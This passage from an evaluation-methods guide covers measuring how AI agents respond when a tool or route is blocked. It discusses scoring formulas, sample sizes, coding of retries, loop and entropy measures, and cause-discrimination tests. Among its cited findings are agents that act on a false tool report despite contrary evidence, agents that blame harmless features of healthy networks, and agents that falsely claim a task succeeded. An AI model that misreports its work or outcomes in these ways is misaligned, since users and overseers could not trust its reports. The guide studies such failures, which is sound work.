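To apply the same method to a blocked task, the tester runs the task with the block in place and tells the agent which alternative to use. Suppose an agent files the sales report in 80% of runs when told to export plain text, in 45% when left to find that route itself, and in 10% when choosing tools at random. Its score is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5, so it uses about half of its ability. If it had succeeded in only 45% of runs when told what to do, its score would be 1, and its failures would not be evidence of rigidity.

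The method assumes that the agent understands how the subtasks fit together. An agent might be able to export plain text when told to but not realise that this would satisfy the finance department. Another control can test for this by removing the spreadsheet tool before the run begins, so that the agent has to plan without it. If the agent succeeds there but not when the tool breaks midway, it has trouble changing course.

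The score does not show how the agent chose the alternative. A list-following agent whose list includes plain text could score 1. The formula also needs an open route. If no action can reach the goal, *R*\* equals *R*₀ and the score is undefined. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar problem for behavioural definitions of goal-directedness. If a mouse cannot reach the cheese, pursuing it looks the same as wandering at random.

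Later work has added further controls. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, could find its way through grids of increasing difficulty. The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. Neither the transformations nor the swap significantly affected performance, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. A tester can run a similar check by renaming or reordering the tools.

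The researchers also tested whether the agent would fetch a key that it needed to open a door, and it did so in every run. But when they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. A blocked-task test needs a similar control, in which the alternative is available but unnecessary. If the agent often exports plain text when the spreadsheet tool works, then exporting plain text after the tool fails is weaker evidence that the agent is responding to the block.

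The same study trained classifiers to read the agent's apparent map of the grid and its planned moves from the model's internal activations. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with these maps. With access to a model's internals, a tester could use such evidence to help tell whether an agent misunderstands which routes are open or understands but fails to act on that knowledge.

### How many runs to make

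The same agent can succeed on a task in one run and fail in the next, so a tester needs enough runs to tell the effect of a block from chance. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the block, and *p̄* is their average, the number of independent runs needed in each arm is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

An experiment needs about 97 runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% with the same probability takes about 390 runs in each arm. With 30 runs in each arm, the chance of detecting the larger fall is about one in three.

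Repeated runs of one task give less information than the same number of runs on different tasks, because some tasks are harder than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. If each task has *T* runs and the two arms use different tasks, the tester needs 1 + (*T* − 1)ρ times as many runs as with one run per task.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) estimated ρ by running two search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step problems. The estimates ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the agent and question difficulty. At those values, with five runs per task, detecting the fall from 60% to 40% would take between 215 and 400 runs in each arm.

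For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks is usually better than adding repeats. The variance of the average success rate is σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*), where *n* is now the number of tasks, *T* is the number of runs per task, σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. With 400 runs in total, only the first term depends on how the tester divides them. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if σ_b² is five times σ_w², 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. But repeats are essential if the tester wants to know how consistently the agent responds to each obstacle.

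Using the same tasks in both arms often reduces the number of runs needed, because the differences in difficulty partly cancel out. If each task has one run in each arm, McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that succeed only without the block, *a*, with the number that succeed only with it, *b*:

χ² = (|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose the number of successes in 100 tasks falls from 60 to 40, with *a* = 30 and *b* = 10. Then χ² is 19²/40, or 9.0, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

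Some runs end before the agent has really tried the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) therefore separates the question of whether a run contains a genuine attempt from that of how much the scores of genuine attempts vary. A blocked task can be analysed the same way, by separating whether the agent reached the block from what it did there. The paper also subtracts each task's average score before pooling tasks, since differences between tasks would otherwise look like differences between agent configurations.

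### When a fault is valid evidence

A silent fault is also a problem because the agent may never see anything that contradicts the false result. Suppose an airline tool reports that it has changed a flight when it has not. One agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and then reads the unchanged reservation. Another reads the unchanged reservation first and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. Only the second agent ignored evidence it already had.

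He and colleagues argue that a fault test supports the claim that an agent ignored contrary evidence only if the evidence was visible before the agent first used the false information. They included a fault only if they could show that an agent with the normal tools could find the evidence in time. They then checked whether the agent in each run had done so. The study covered five agents and 1,191 runs with faults, in simulated shops and airlines.

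In the main analysis of the false flight changes, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The agent never saw the true reservation in 57 of those runs, and saw it only after relying on the report in another 27. In the remaining 17, the agent relied on the report despite having seen contrary evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs but never saw the true reservation, so its results don't show how it would have treated the evidence.

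Another fault gave agents much stronger evidence of an error. The researchers changed a trip's return date to one before the outbound flight, so the contradiction was visible within a single tool result. Agents still relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

The same agent facing the same fault can get the evidence in time on one run and not on another. This happened in 11 of the 89 combinations of agent and case that were run more than once. Removing a small cue, a prompt to reread the reservation, cut the number of runs in which the evidence arrived in time from 54 of 115 to 0, and raised the number in which the agent relied on the false report from 76 to all 115.

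In a replanning test like the one with the expired login, the tester should likewise report how often the agent looked in the log and, separately, what it did after looking. Comparing runs in which the agent looked with runs in which it didn't can mislead, because the agent chose whether to look. To measure how the log entry affects what the agent does, the tester can put it in the prompt for a randomly chosen half of the runs.

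The timing of the evidence also affects what counts as recovery. Agents that saw the true reservation too late no longer endorsed the false report by the end in 26 of 27 runs, while agents that saw it in time still endorsed the report at the end in 14 of 17. These figures don't measure whether the agent went on to change the flight, which the tester can learn only by checking the reservation.

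## Coding what the agent does next and measuring its variety

To compare agents, or one agent under different blocks, the tester has to sort the calls that follow a block into types. Each attempt needs one label for how it differs from the call that failed and another for the means it uses.

### Coding each move

Six codes cover most of what an agent does after a failure. The examples come from the failed sales export.

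| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical retry | Same tool and same arguments, ignoring formatting | Calls the spreadsheet export again |
| Retry with changed arguments | Same tool, at least one different argument | Exports with a longer time limit, or asks for plain text |
| Probe | An action that can reveal the cause but would not itself advance the goal | Opens the export log |
| Equivalent substitute | A different tool that supplies what the blocked one would have supplied | Creates the spreadsheet with another program |
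| Different intermediate step | A new step that removes the obstacle or makes the blocked step unnecessary | Renews the expired login |
| Stop and report | Ends the run and says what failed | Tells the user that the export is not working |

An agent that ends the run and falsely claims success needs a code of its own, because it stopped without reporting.

Some calls are hard to classify. Under the rule in the table, exporting a one-row spreadsheet is a probe rather than a retry, because a one-row file would not satisfy the finance department even if the export worked. The coder should split any single command that contains several attempts, such as "try the server, and if that fails use the local copy". For retries, the coder should record how long the agent waited, since an identical call five minutes later may be a sensible response to a temporary block.

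### Grouping attempts into route classes

A route class is a group of attempts that use the same underlying means. Asking the export tool for plain text is a retry with changed arguments, but it belongs to a new route class because it doesn't need the component that writes spreadsheets. Two tools with different names may send requests to the same server, in which case switching between them doesn't change the route class.

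The tester can define the classes by listing the components an attempt might rely on, such as the data source, server, login and output format. Attempts that rely on the same components belong to the same class. A longer timeout or a different header (extra information sent with a web request) doesn't create a new class, unless the header carries a different login.

Suppose an agent needs a data file from a web service and its first call fails. It then makes six more attempts:

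- It repeats the call twice.
- It repeats the call with a longer timeout.
- It calls a second endpoint, another web address that supplies the file, twice with different headers.
- It opens a copy of the file on the local disk, which works.

As text, these are five distinct calls. As means, they are three route classes: the first endpoint, the second endpoint and the local file.

The tester should define the classes before seeing the results and use the same ones for every block. Otherwise, a difference between blocks could come from the coding. Coders should not know which cause the tester planted. They should work from the calls and results rather than the agent's own account, because an agent can describe a repeated call as a new approach.

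### Checking the coders

Two people should code a sample of runs independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading if one code is very common, so testers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of moves on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each code. Suppose they agree on 80% of moves. If both code 60% of moves as identical retries and 8% as each of the other five types, κ is 0.67. If both code 85% as identical retries and 3% as each of the others, κ is only 0.27.

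The tester can check whether coders agree on route classes by comparing which pairs of attempts each coder put together. The six attempts above form 15 pairs. If a second coder puts the longer-timeout call in a class of its own, the coders still agree on 13 pairs, or 87%. But the second coder now has four classes instead of three, so a small disagreement about pairs can noticeably change a measure of variety.

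A language model can do the coding if the tester checks its results against human coding. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by AI safety institutes and other government bodies, compared two model judges with human annotators. On Farsi-language tasks, the judges disagreed with the annotators in 22% and 27% of cases about whether an agent had behaved safely. When one judge erred, it was mostly too lenient on fraud tasks but more often too strict on tasks involving sensitive information, so a single correction factor would not have fixed its errors.

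Models are bad at diagnosing an entire trajectory at once. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, planted ten types of failure in 303 trajectories, including "step loops", in which an agent repeats earlier steps without justification. Given a whole trajectory and the list of types, GPT-5.1 named the right type in 18% of cases and the exact step in 4%. A method that divided the trajectory into labelled steps and then checked for each type separately raised these figures to 46% and 31%. Coding one move after a known failure should be easier, but these results are still a reason to give the model one move at a time.

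### Published measures of change and repetition

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, measured how agents responded to 6,617 errors while using scientific software. Let *a*ₜ be the agent's action at step *t* and *y*ₜ its result. The four measures are:

- Adaptation = P(*a*ₜ₊₁ ≠ *a*ₜ | *y*ₜ = fail)
- Tuning = P(*y*ₜ₊₁ = success | *y*ₜ = fail, *a*ₜ₊₁ ≠ *a*ₜ, same tool)
- Switching = P(*y*ₜ₊₁ = success | *y*ₜ = fail, *a*ₜ₊₁ ≠ *a*ₜ, different tool)
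- Loop escape = 1 − P(*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ, *y*ₜ₊₁ = fail | *y*ₜ = fail)

Adaptation is the share of failures after which the agent does anything different. Tuning is how often a changed call to the same tool works, and switching is how often a call to a different tool works. The median adaptation rate across models was 32.9%, so the typical model repeated the same call after about two-thirds of its errors. The reported rates were 6.6% for tuning, 15.3% for switching and 35.7% for loop escape.

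Loop escape adds little to adaptation. By definition, it equals adaptation plus the share of failures after which an identical retry succeeds. The published figures for the two measures differ by only 2.8 points, which suggests that identical retries rarely worked, although the gap between medians across models may not equal that share exactly. Many of these retries probably could not have worked. In the paper's example, the call failed because a parameter was missing, so repeating it unchanged could not have helped.

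The formulas also fail to measure whether the agent used evidence about the cause. Under the switching formula, any call to another tool that runs without an error counts as a success, even if it only lists the files in a folder. In the sales example, the diagnosing agent scores 100% on switching because it opened the log, and the list-following agent scores 100% on tuning because its plain-text export worked.

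Each measure covers only the agent's next step, so an average over all steps can hide large changes during a run. Shen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 made a correct move immediately after an error 57% of the time at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. Selection could explain part of this variation, since only unfinished runs reach the later steps. Testers should therefore report results separately for each number of fallback moves the agent has already made.

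*TIDE* (2026) measures repetition through the state of the environment. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state without passing through any state twice on the way. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A loop is a cycle that exactly repeats the one immediately before it. The loop ratio is

LR = actions in loops / all actions.

The paper reports this ratio for 17 models in five simulated environments. The ratio varied greatly between environments, even for the same model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct spent 36.7% of its actions in loops on a shopping site but 0.3% in a text-based household. Phi-4-reasoning reached 35.7% on the shopping site but at most 5.2% elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 0.2%.

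*TIDE* concludes that larger models in the same family consistently loop less, but its results include an exception. Moving from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to the 30-billion-parameter version cut the loop ratio from 36.7% to 5.7% on the shopping site but raised it from 32.0% to 37.7% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid. A loop ratio from one environment is therefore weak evidence of how rigid an agent is in general.

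The definition also misses loops in which an agent alternates between two failing calls, neither of which changes the environment. Each call is a cycle, but it never matches the cycle just before it, so the loop ratio is zero however long the agent continues.

An agent may also loop because it is carrying out the right plan poorly, for example by repeatedly missing a button. In recordings of agents operating a desktop computer, clicks made up 31% to 57% of the actions in loops. The paper suggests that the agents had trouble locating items on the screen.

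*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines looping from the calls and results alone. A step is a looping action if the agent made the same call, with the same arguments, and got the same result at any earlier point in the run. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action. This definition catches the alternating agent and does not count a repeated call that returns something new.

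On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had access to its full history. When the scaffold summarised the history each time it exceeded 4,096 tokens (units of text), the rate rose to 57.3%. In a separate test, removing the record of the latest call raised the chance of immediately repeating that call from 3.3% to 48.8%. Two agents' loop rates are therefore comparable only if both have access to the same amount of their history.

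The loop rate counts even one repeat with the same result as looping. In the sales example, the diagnosing agent and the list-following agent both repeat the export once and get the same message, so both runs count, although one retry was sensible. Trivial differences in the output can also hide loops. If each error message includes the time, for example, no two observations match, so the tester should remove such details before comparing results.

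A filter that blocks repeated calls can also hide loops. Chen and colleagues added one that returned the earlier result instead. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the filter. A tester should therefore code the calls an agent proposes as well as those the scaffold runs.

Runs with loops fail more often, but removing loops does not necessarily make an agent better at finding alternatives. Across six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. Chen and colleagues then trained models to avoid their own looping actions. Two larger models gained about seven points in task success, but Qwen3-8B's success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, even though its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%.

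Seah and colleagues used two simpler rules on two unnamed models, E and F, which were solving cybersecurity puzzles. A run showed "repetitive action" if the agent made exactly the same call on three or more consecutive turns. It showed "stagnant reasoning" if the similarity between two consecutive passages of the agent's reasoning was above 75%. The similarity measure was the Jaccard index,

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

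which, if *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two passages, is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive action | 28.9% of runs | 12.4% of runs |
| Stagnant reasoning | 55.3% of runs | 3.6% of runs |

At least 26% of Model E's runs must have contained stagnant reasoning without three identical calls in a row, so the two rules are not interchangeable. Model F's lower figures are not proof that it adapted better. It gave up in about 40% of its failed runs under the standard prompt, compared with less than 10% for Model E, and a run that ends early has less time to become repetitive.

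The repetitive-action rule ignores what the calls return. The report's example is an agent that entered "HEAD NORTH" three times. If that was a command in a navigation game, each entry could have moved the agent to a new place. OpenHands, a platform for software agents, avoids this problem by requiring the same action and the same observation four times in a row.

The measures give different results for the agent that needed a data file. The table covers its failed first call and the six attempts that followed. The table is based on the assumptions that the two endpoints are separate tools, that every failure returns the same message, and that failed calls change nothing.

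| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Adaptation | 4 of 6 failures, or 67% |
| Tuning | 0 of 2 |
| Switching | 1 of 2 |
| Loop escape | 67% |
| *TIDE* loop ratio | 2 of 7 actions, or 29% |
| *DeLoop* definition | Looping run, with two looping actions |
| Three identical calls in a row | Repetitive |
| OpenHands rule | Not stuck |

### Entropy and the effective number of routes

Measures of repetition don't show how many different means an agent tried. Entropy does, and it takes account of how evenly the agent spread its attempts. If *p*ᵢ is the share of attempts in route class *i*, then

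*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The effective number of routes is 2^*H*, the number of equally common routes that would give the same entropy. In the example, three of the six attempts use the first endpoint, two use the second and one uses the local file, so the entropy is 1.46 bits and the effective number is 2.75.

The grouping strongly affects the result. Counting each distinct call as a separate route gives the same attempts an entropy of 2.25 bits and an effective number of 4.76. Moving only the longer-timeout call into its own class, as the second coder did, gives 1.92 bits and 3.78. Testers should therefore publish their class definitions with the score.

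Entropy also depends on the number of attempts. If an agent chooses at random among six routes, its entropy approaches log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, over a long run. In only six attempts, it will usually repeat some routes and miss others, and its entropy averages about 1.86 bits. An agent that keeps trying can therefore look more inventive than one that succeeds or stops early. Comparing the same number of attempts from each run removes this effect.

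### Distance, similarity and novelty

Route classes treat any two routes as either the same or completely different. Edit distance measures how much they differ by counting the fewest steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one route into the other. Changing "query the database, export a spreadsheet" to "query the database, export plain text" takes one replacement. Dividing by the length of the longer route, here two steps, gives 0.5.

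Edit distance can exaggerate trivial changes and understate important ones. If an agent queries two databases in the opposite order, the distance is 2, even if the order makes no difference. If it guesses instead of querying a company's database, the distance is only 1.

The Vendi score combines similarity with the effective number of routes. The tester gives every pair of attempts a similarity from 0 to 1 and puts these values in a matrix *K*, with 1 for each attempt's similarity to itself. For *n* attempts,

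Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, a standard set of numbers computed from a matrix. If attempts in the same class have similarity 1 and all other pairs have 0, the score equals the effective number of routes, 2.75 in the example. If the tester decides that the two endpoints are half-similar because both depend on the network, it falls to 2.47.

The score is only as good as the similarity values used to compute it. A measure based on wording might treat the spreadsheet and plain-text exports as almost identical, because the calls differ by one word. A test of replanning should base similarity on which components the attempts share.

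Novelty compares an agent's routes with what the same agent has done before. A simple measure is the share of its attempts that use a route class absent from a reference set of runs. Two reference sets are useful:

- Unblocked runs of the same task, which the tester already needs as a control, show which routes the agent takes anyway.
- Earlier runs with other blocks show its usual fallback moves. If it exports plain text after every failure, that route may be new compared with unblocked runs but is still part of its stock.

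A small reference set makes familiar routes look new. If an agent uses a route in 2% of unblocked runs, there is a 36% chance that the route won't appear in a reference set of 50 such runs. A new route also isn't evidence of replanning by itself, since an agent that acts at random will produce some new routes too.

### How variety changes with the obstacle

Variety is informative only when the tester compares different blocks. The agent that chooses at random among six routes has an entropy score close to the maximum, while a perfect replanner that needs only one new route scores zero, as does an agent that always exports plain text.

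More variety can accompany worse performance. Seah and colleagues measured "approach diversity" by counting distinct tool messages, and they varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random as it increases. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's count rose by about 142% and its average score fell by about 39%. Any change in text counts as a new approach under this measure, so many of the additional messages may have been the same approach in different words.

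What matters is how much of the variety depends on the obstacle. To measure this, the tester can pool an agent's choices across obstacles, calculate their entropy and subtract the average entropy within each obstacle. The difference is the mutual information between route and obstacle:

*I* = *H*(all obstacles together) − average *H*(within one obstacle).

Suppose a tester plants four obstacles equally often and records the first new route the agent takes after seeing evidence of the cause.

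| Agent | Entropy, all obstacles | Average entropy within an obstacle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exports plain text | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Chooses at random among four routes | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Uses a different, suitable route for each obstacle | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Only the third agent's choices depend on the obstacle. In real data, the difference will usually be slightly above zero even for an agent that chooses at random. With four routes and ten runs for each of four obstacles, chance alone produces about 0.2 bits. The tester can estimate this baseline by shuffling the obstacle labels many times and recalculating the difference.

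A large difference is evidence of replanning only if the routes also suit the obstacles and all the obstacles produce the same error message.

The tester should also compare moves at the same position, such as the first move after the evidence appears. If the tester looks only at the route that finally succeeded, an agent working through a fixed list will look like a perfect replanner, because it stops at the first item that overcomes the obstacle. Pooling all its attempts has a similar problem, since the agent may make one move at some obstacles and five at others.

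## Changing the cause of the block while the symptom stays the same

Taking different routes around different obstacles is weak evidence that an agent is replanning if it could have a stock move for each error message. A tester can rule this out by keeping the task and the error message the same in every run and changing only the cause of the block.

### Two causes behind one message

Suppose the export tool in the sales example returns "export failed (code 1)" both when the agent's login has expired and when the finance department's folder has reached its file limit. Each cause applies in half of the runs, chosen at random, and the export log records which one it is.

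| Agent's move | Expired login | Full folder |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the export | Fails | Fails |
| Export plain text | Fails | Fails |
| Renew the login and export again | Works | Fails |
| Export to the department's overflow folder | Fails | Works |
| Email the report to the department | Works | Works |

The tester should prevent the agent from emailing the report, because an agent that does this after any failed export would succeed under both causes without learning which one it faces. Renewing the login and using the overflow folder are informative because each works for only one cause.

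Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill2Env*, provide a recipe for tasks of this kind. Their system builds practice environments for agents from a pool of "difficulty patterns", initially 100 of them. The pattern "cause discrimination" calls for several causes that produce the same symptom within one component, and for probes that tell them apart. The designer makes the task harder by adding causes. Applied to the export tool, and combined with some of the system's other rules, the recipe is:

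1. Choose one component that can fail in several ways.
2. Plant causes that need different remedies, and give them all the same error message.
3. Put evidence that separates the causes where the agent can reach it, such as in a log.
4. Write down what the instructions tell the agent, what it has to find and what it has to infer. Here the agent has to find the log entry and infer the remedy.
5. After the agent applies a remedy, repeat the check that originally failed.

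*Skill2Env* also rewrites tasks to make them harder when its test agent scores above 0.7. A tester should freeze the task before comparing causes, because the rewriting could otherwise change the agent's behaviour. *Skill2Env* is meant to produce training data, so some models may have learned to open a log after every failure, which is one reason to test invented obstacles as well.

The planted causes should be real faults. In *SREGym*, a benchmark in which agents repair cloud software, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that create only the symptom, because the agent can clear it only by stopping the testing tool. If the export tool returned an error whatever the agent did, renewing an expired login would look like the wrong remedy.

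The symptom includes more than the text of the message. An upload may fail at once if the login has expired, but only after the file has been sent if the folder is full. The tester should match the delay, and anything else the agent receives, across the two causes.

### Before and after the agent reads the log

Even a perfect replanner can't base its first move on a cause it has no evidence of, so a tester can't use identical first moves under both causes to judge whether an agent replans. If the first moves differ by more than chance, information about the cause has leaked to the agent, perhaps through the delay.

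It matters whether the agent looks for the cause and whether its next remedy matches what it found. The two causes can be compared fairly using only the runs in which the agent opened the log, because the agent's situation was the same under both causes when it decided to open it.

An agent that skips the log is not necessarily rigid, since trying a remedy also provides information. If renewing the login does not help, the folder must be full. Suppose there are two equally likely causes, and their remedies take equal effort. An agent that tries the remedies in turn needs 1.5 on average, while one that reads the log first needs only one, so reading the log saves effort only if it takes less than half as much as a remedy. With four causes, trying remedies in turn takes 2.5 on average, so reading the log saves effort if it takes less than one and a half times as much as a remedy. Failing to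 look is therefore stronger evidence of rigidity when there are more possible causes.

Because a failed remedy is informative, the tester should score only the first one.

Control runs show whether the contents of the log matter. In these runs, the log contains only the line "export failed", whatever the cause.

| Agent | After a log that names the cause | After an uninformative log |
|---|---|---|
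| Opens logs as a stock move | Same choice of remedy under both causes | Same choice as before |
| Replans | Remedy that matches the cause | Looks for other evidence, tries the cheaper remedy or reports that the cause is unclear |

Models may handle uninformative evidence badly even when they can use good evidence. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models two rival explanations, each with its predicted result, and an observed result that fitted both about equally well. The models gave the correct answer, "undetermined", in only 30% to 53% of 43 cases. They usually chose the explanation with the numerically closer prediction. An agent that confidently picks a remedy after an uninformative log may have the same tendency, so the tester should compare its choices with those it makes when the log shows the cause.

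Another useful control is a run with no fault. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on user complaints about simulated computer networks. When a complaint named the wrong cause of a real fault, the agents' accuracy was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with correct complaints, which suggests that they checked the network themselves. But in the 72 scenarios where the network was healthy, agents often kept probing until they found something harmless to blame. SADE, a specialised troubleshooting agent, reported a false fault in 24% of the healthy networks, and Claude Code did so in 11%. In the sales example, the equivalent is a run in which the file arrived and the error message was wrong.

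When the remedy does not match the evidence, the tester should record where the agent's diagnosis went wrong. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) describes three ways agents misdiagnose a software failure. They settle on an early suspect, invent a cause, or abandon a source of evidence after a query fails or returns nothing. An agent makes the third mistake if it gives up on the export log after failing to open it.

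### Mutual information between cause and remedy

Mutual information, used earlier for obstacles and routes, also applies to causes and remedies. For a cause *C* and the agent's first move after reading the log, *M*, it can be written as

*I*(*C*; *M*) = Σ P(*c*, *m*) log₂ [P(*c*, *m*) / (P(*c*)P(*m*))],

where the sum covers every combination of cause and move. It compares how often each combination occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated.

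An agent scores 0 bits if it repeats the export in 60% of runs and renews the login in the other 40%, whichever cause is present. The two causes are equally frequent, so it repeats the export under an expired login in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of all runs, which is the share expected if cause and move were unrelated. The other three combinations also match their expected shares, so every logarithm is zero.

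A second agent picks the matching remedy 80% of the time under each cause.

| | Renews the login | Uses the overflow folder |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Full folder | 0.1 | 0.4 |

It uses each remedy in half of all runs, so each cell would be 0.25 if cause and remedy were unrelated. The mutual information is

*I* = 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

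An agent that always picks the matching remedy scores the maximum of 1 bit. One that picks it 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, because the scale is not linear.

The measure does not show whether the remedies were right. An agent that picks the wrong remedy 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, so the tester should report the share of matching remedies too. The tester should also score the runs in which the agent opens the log separately from those in which it does not. Suppose an agent opens the log in half of its runs, always picks the right remedy when it does, and otherwise chooses between the two at random. It scores 1 bit with the log and 0 without it, but pooling all the runs gives 0.19 bits.

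The causes should be equally frequent. If the login has expired in 90% of runs, an agent that always renews it is right 90% of the time but scores 0 bits. Agents commonly reach correct diagnoses without full evidence. On one system in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud failures, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 67% of medium-difficulty faults but collected the complete evidence in only 18% of cases. It may have inferred the rest from partial evidence or guessed a common fault, and the two percentages are not enough to tell which.

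As with obstacles and routes, chance alone pushes the score above zero in small samples. For *r* causes, *s* types of move and *N* runs, the average excess when cause and move are unrelated is roughly

(*r* − 1)(*s* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2) bits.

With two causes and 20 runs, this is 0.04 bits if the tester distinguishes two types of move and 0.18 bits if they distinguish six. Distinguishing more types of move can therefore make an agent look more responsive to the cause.

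A permutation test shows whether chance could explain a score. The tester shuffles the cause labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data. With ten runs per cause and eight matching remedies under each, the score is 0.28 bits, and only 2.3% of shuffles reach it. With five runs per cause and four matching remedies under each, the score is the same, but 21% of shuffles reach it. If the runs cover several tasks, the tester should shuffle labels only within each task, so that differences between tasks do not affect the result.

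### When the working tools change without notice

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* examines a harder case, in which there is no log. The agent receives a series of similar requests to find a meeting time and draft a message. Three groups of five tools are available for finding the time. They take the same inputs and return the same kind of result, but only one group works at a time. The others fail without explanation, so the agent has to try a group to find out whether it works.

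Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The experimenter then saves the session and continues it in three copies. In one copy group A works again, in another group C works for the first time, and in the third, the no-shift control, group B keeps working. After another 25 turns, each of the two copies with a shift splits into three in the same way, for a total of nine endpoints. Each model runs the whole schedule from 16 different starting sequences, or "prefixes". The copies have the same history, so consistent differences between them come from the change in the tools.

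For each period after a possible change, *s*ₖ is the share of time-finding calls that go to the working group. The set-shifting accuracy multiplies these shares:

Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*_K.

Φ is the probability that calls picked at random, one from each period, all went to the right group. An agent that stays with a working group and switches after a failure will, at worst, try both wrong groups before finding the right one. Over 25 turns, it then makes 25 of its 27 calls to the right group, a share of 0.93. Two such periods give a Φ of 0.86.

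The first version of the paper tested two open-weight models, MiMo-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found that both settled into a fixed routine within a few turns of each change. MiMo's routine depended on which groups it had used before, and DeepSeek's on which group it chose at the start. A revised version added Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.5, and the finding no longer held for every model. GPT-5.5 called the same combination of groups throughout a period only 9% of the time, far less often than the other three.

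The table compares the no-shift control with the change from B to C. A turn counts as complete if the agent called the working group at least once, used all the supporting tools it needed and took no forbidden action.

| Model | Φ, B keeps working | Φ, C replaces B | Turns completed, B keeps working | Turns completed, C replaces B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.38 | 94% | 66% |
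| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.15 | 80% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 98% | 87% |

GPT-5.5's score of 0.14 is weak evidence of severe rigidity, because it scored only 0.28 in the control, where nothing changed. It routinely called other groups alongside the working one, which lowers Φ even if the agent never misses the working group. For example, an agent that calls all three groups once per turn has a Φ of 1/9 after two periods. DeepSeek's fall from 0.82 to 0.38 is much better evidence of a failure to follow the change.

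Even then, returning to the old group counts as perseveration only if the agent had settled on it. DeepSeek had made at least 80% of its recent calls to group B in 12 of 16 prefixes, and Gemini had in 10. After settling on B, DeepSeek went back to it in 100% of the turns in which it missed C, and Gemini did in 93%. GPT-5.5 and MiMo had settled on B in only two prefixes each.

Tool descriptions also affect how many tools an agent calls. In a cloud storage task, GPT-5.5 called all five tool groups on every turn when their descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but about one when the descriptions presented them as rival providers.

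Smaller follow-up experiments support the main pattern. DeepSeek, MiMo and GPT-5.5 behaved similarly in a second scaffold, with four runs each. Claude Opus 4.8, in six runs, also hedged when group C took over. It completed 99% of turns but sent only 34% of its calls to C. When group A returned, Opus sent 97% of its calls to A.

Some models could follow the changes but did not do so by default. Adding an instruction to reuse whatever had just worked and to switch groups after a failure raised GPT-5.5's average Φ from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but barely affected MiMo or Gemini.

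The success of that prompt also limits what a high score can show. An agent can follow the fixed rule "stay after a success, switch after a failure" without knowing why a tool failed, so the experiment tests for perseveration rather than for replanning according to the cause.

It may also overstate rigidity, because the blocked tools were not always essential. In one published run, DeepSeek kept calling group A after group C had taken over. When both calls failed, it took a meeting time from a tool meant for comparing time zones and drafted a message proposing 1:30 pm in Room 2A. Another run, which did find the working group, arrived at the same time and room, so the first agent had little reason to keep looking. A tester should make sure the agent can't get what it needs from the supporting tools.

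### Repairing a system without diagnosing it

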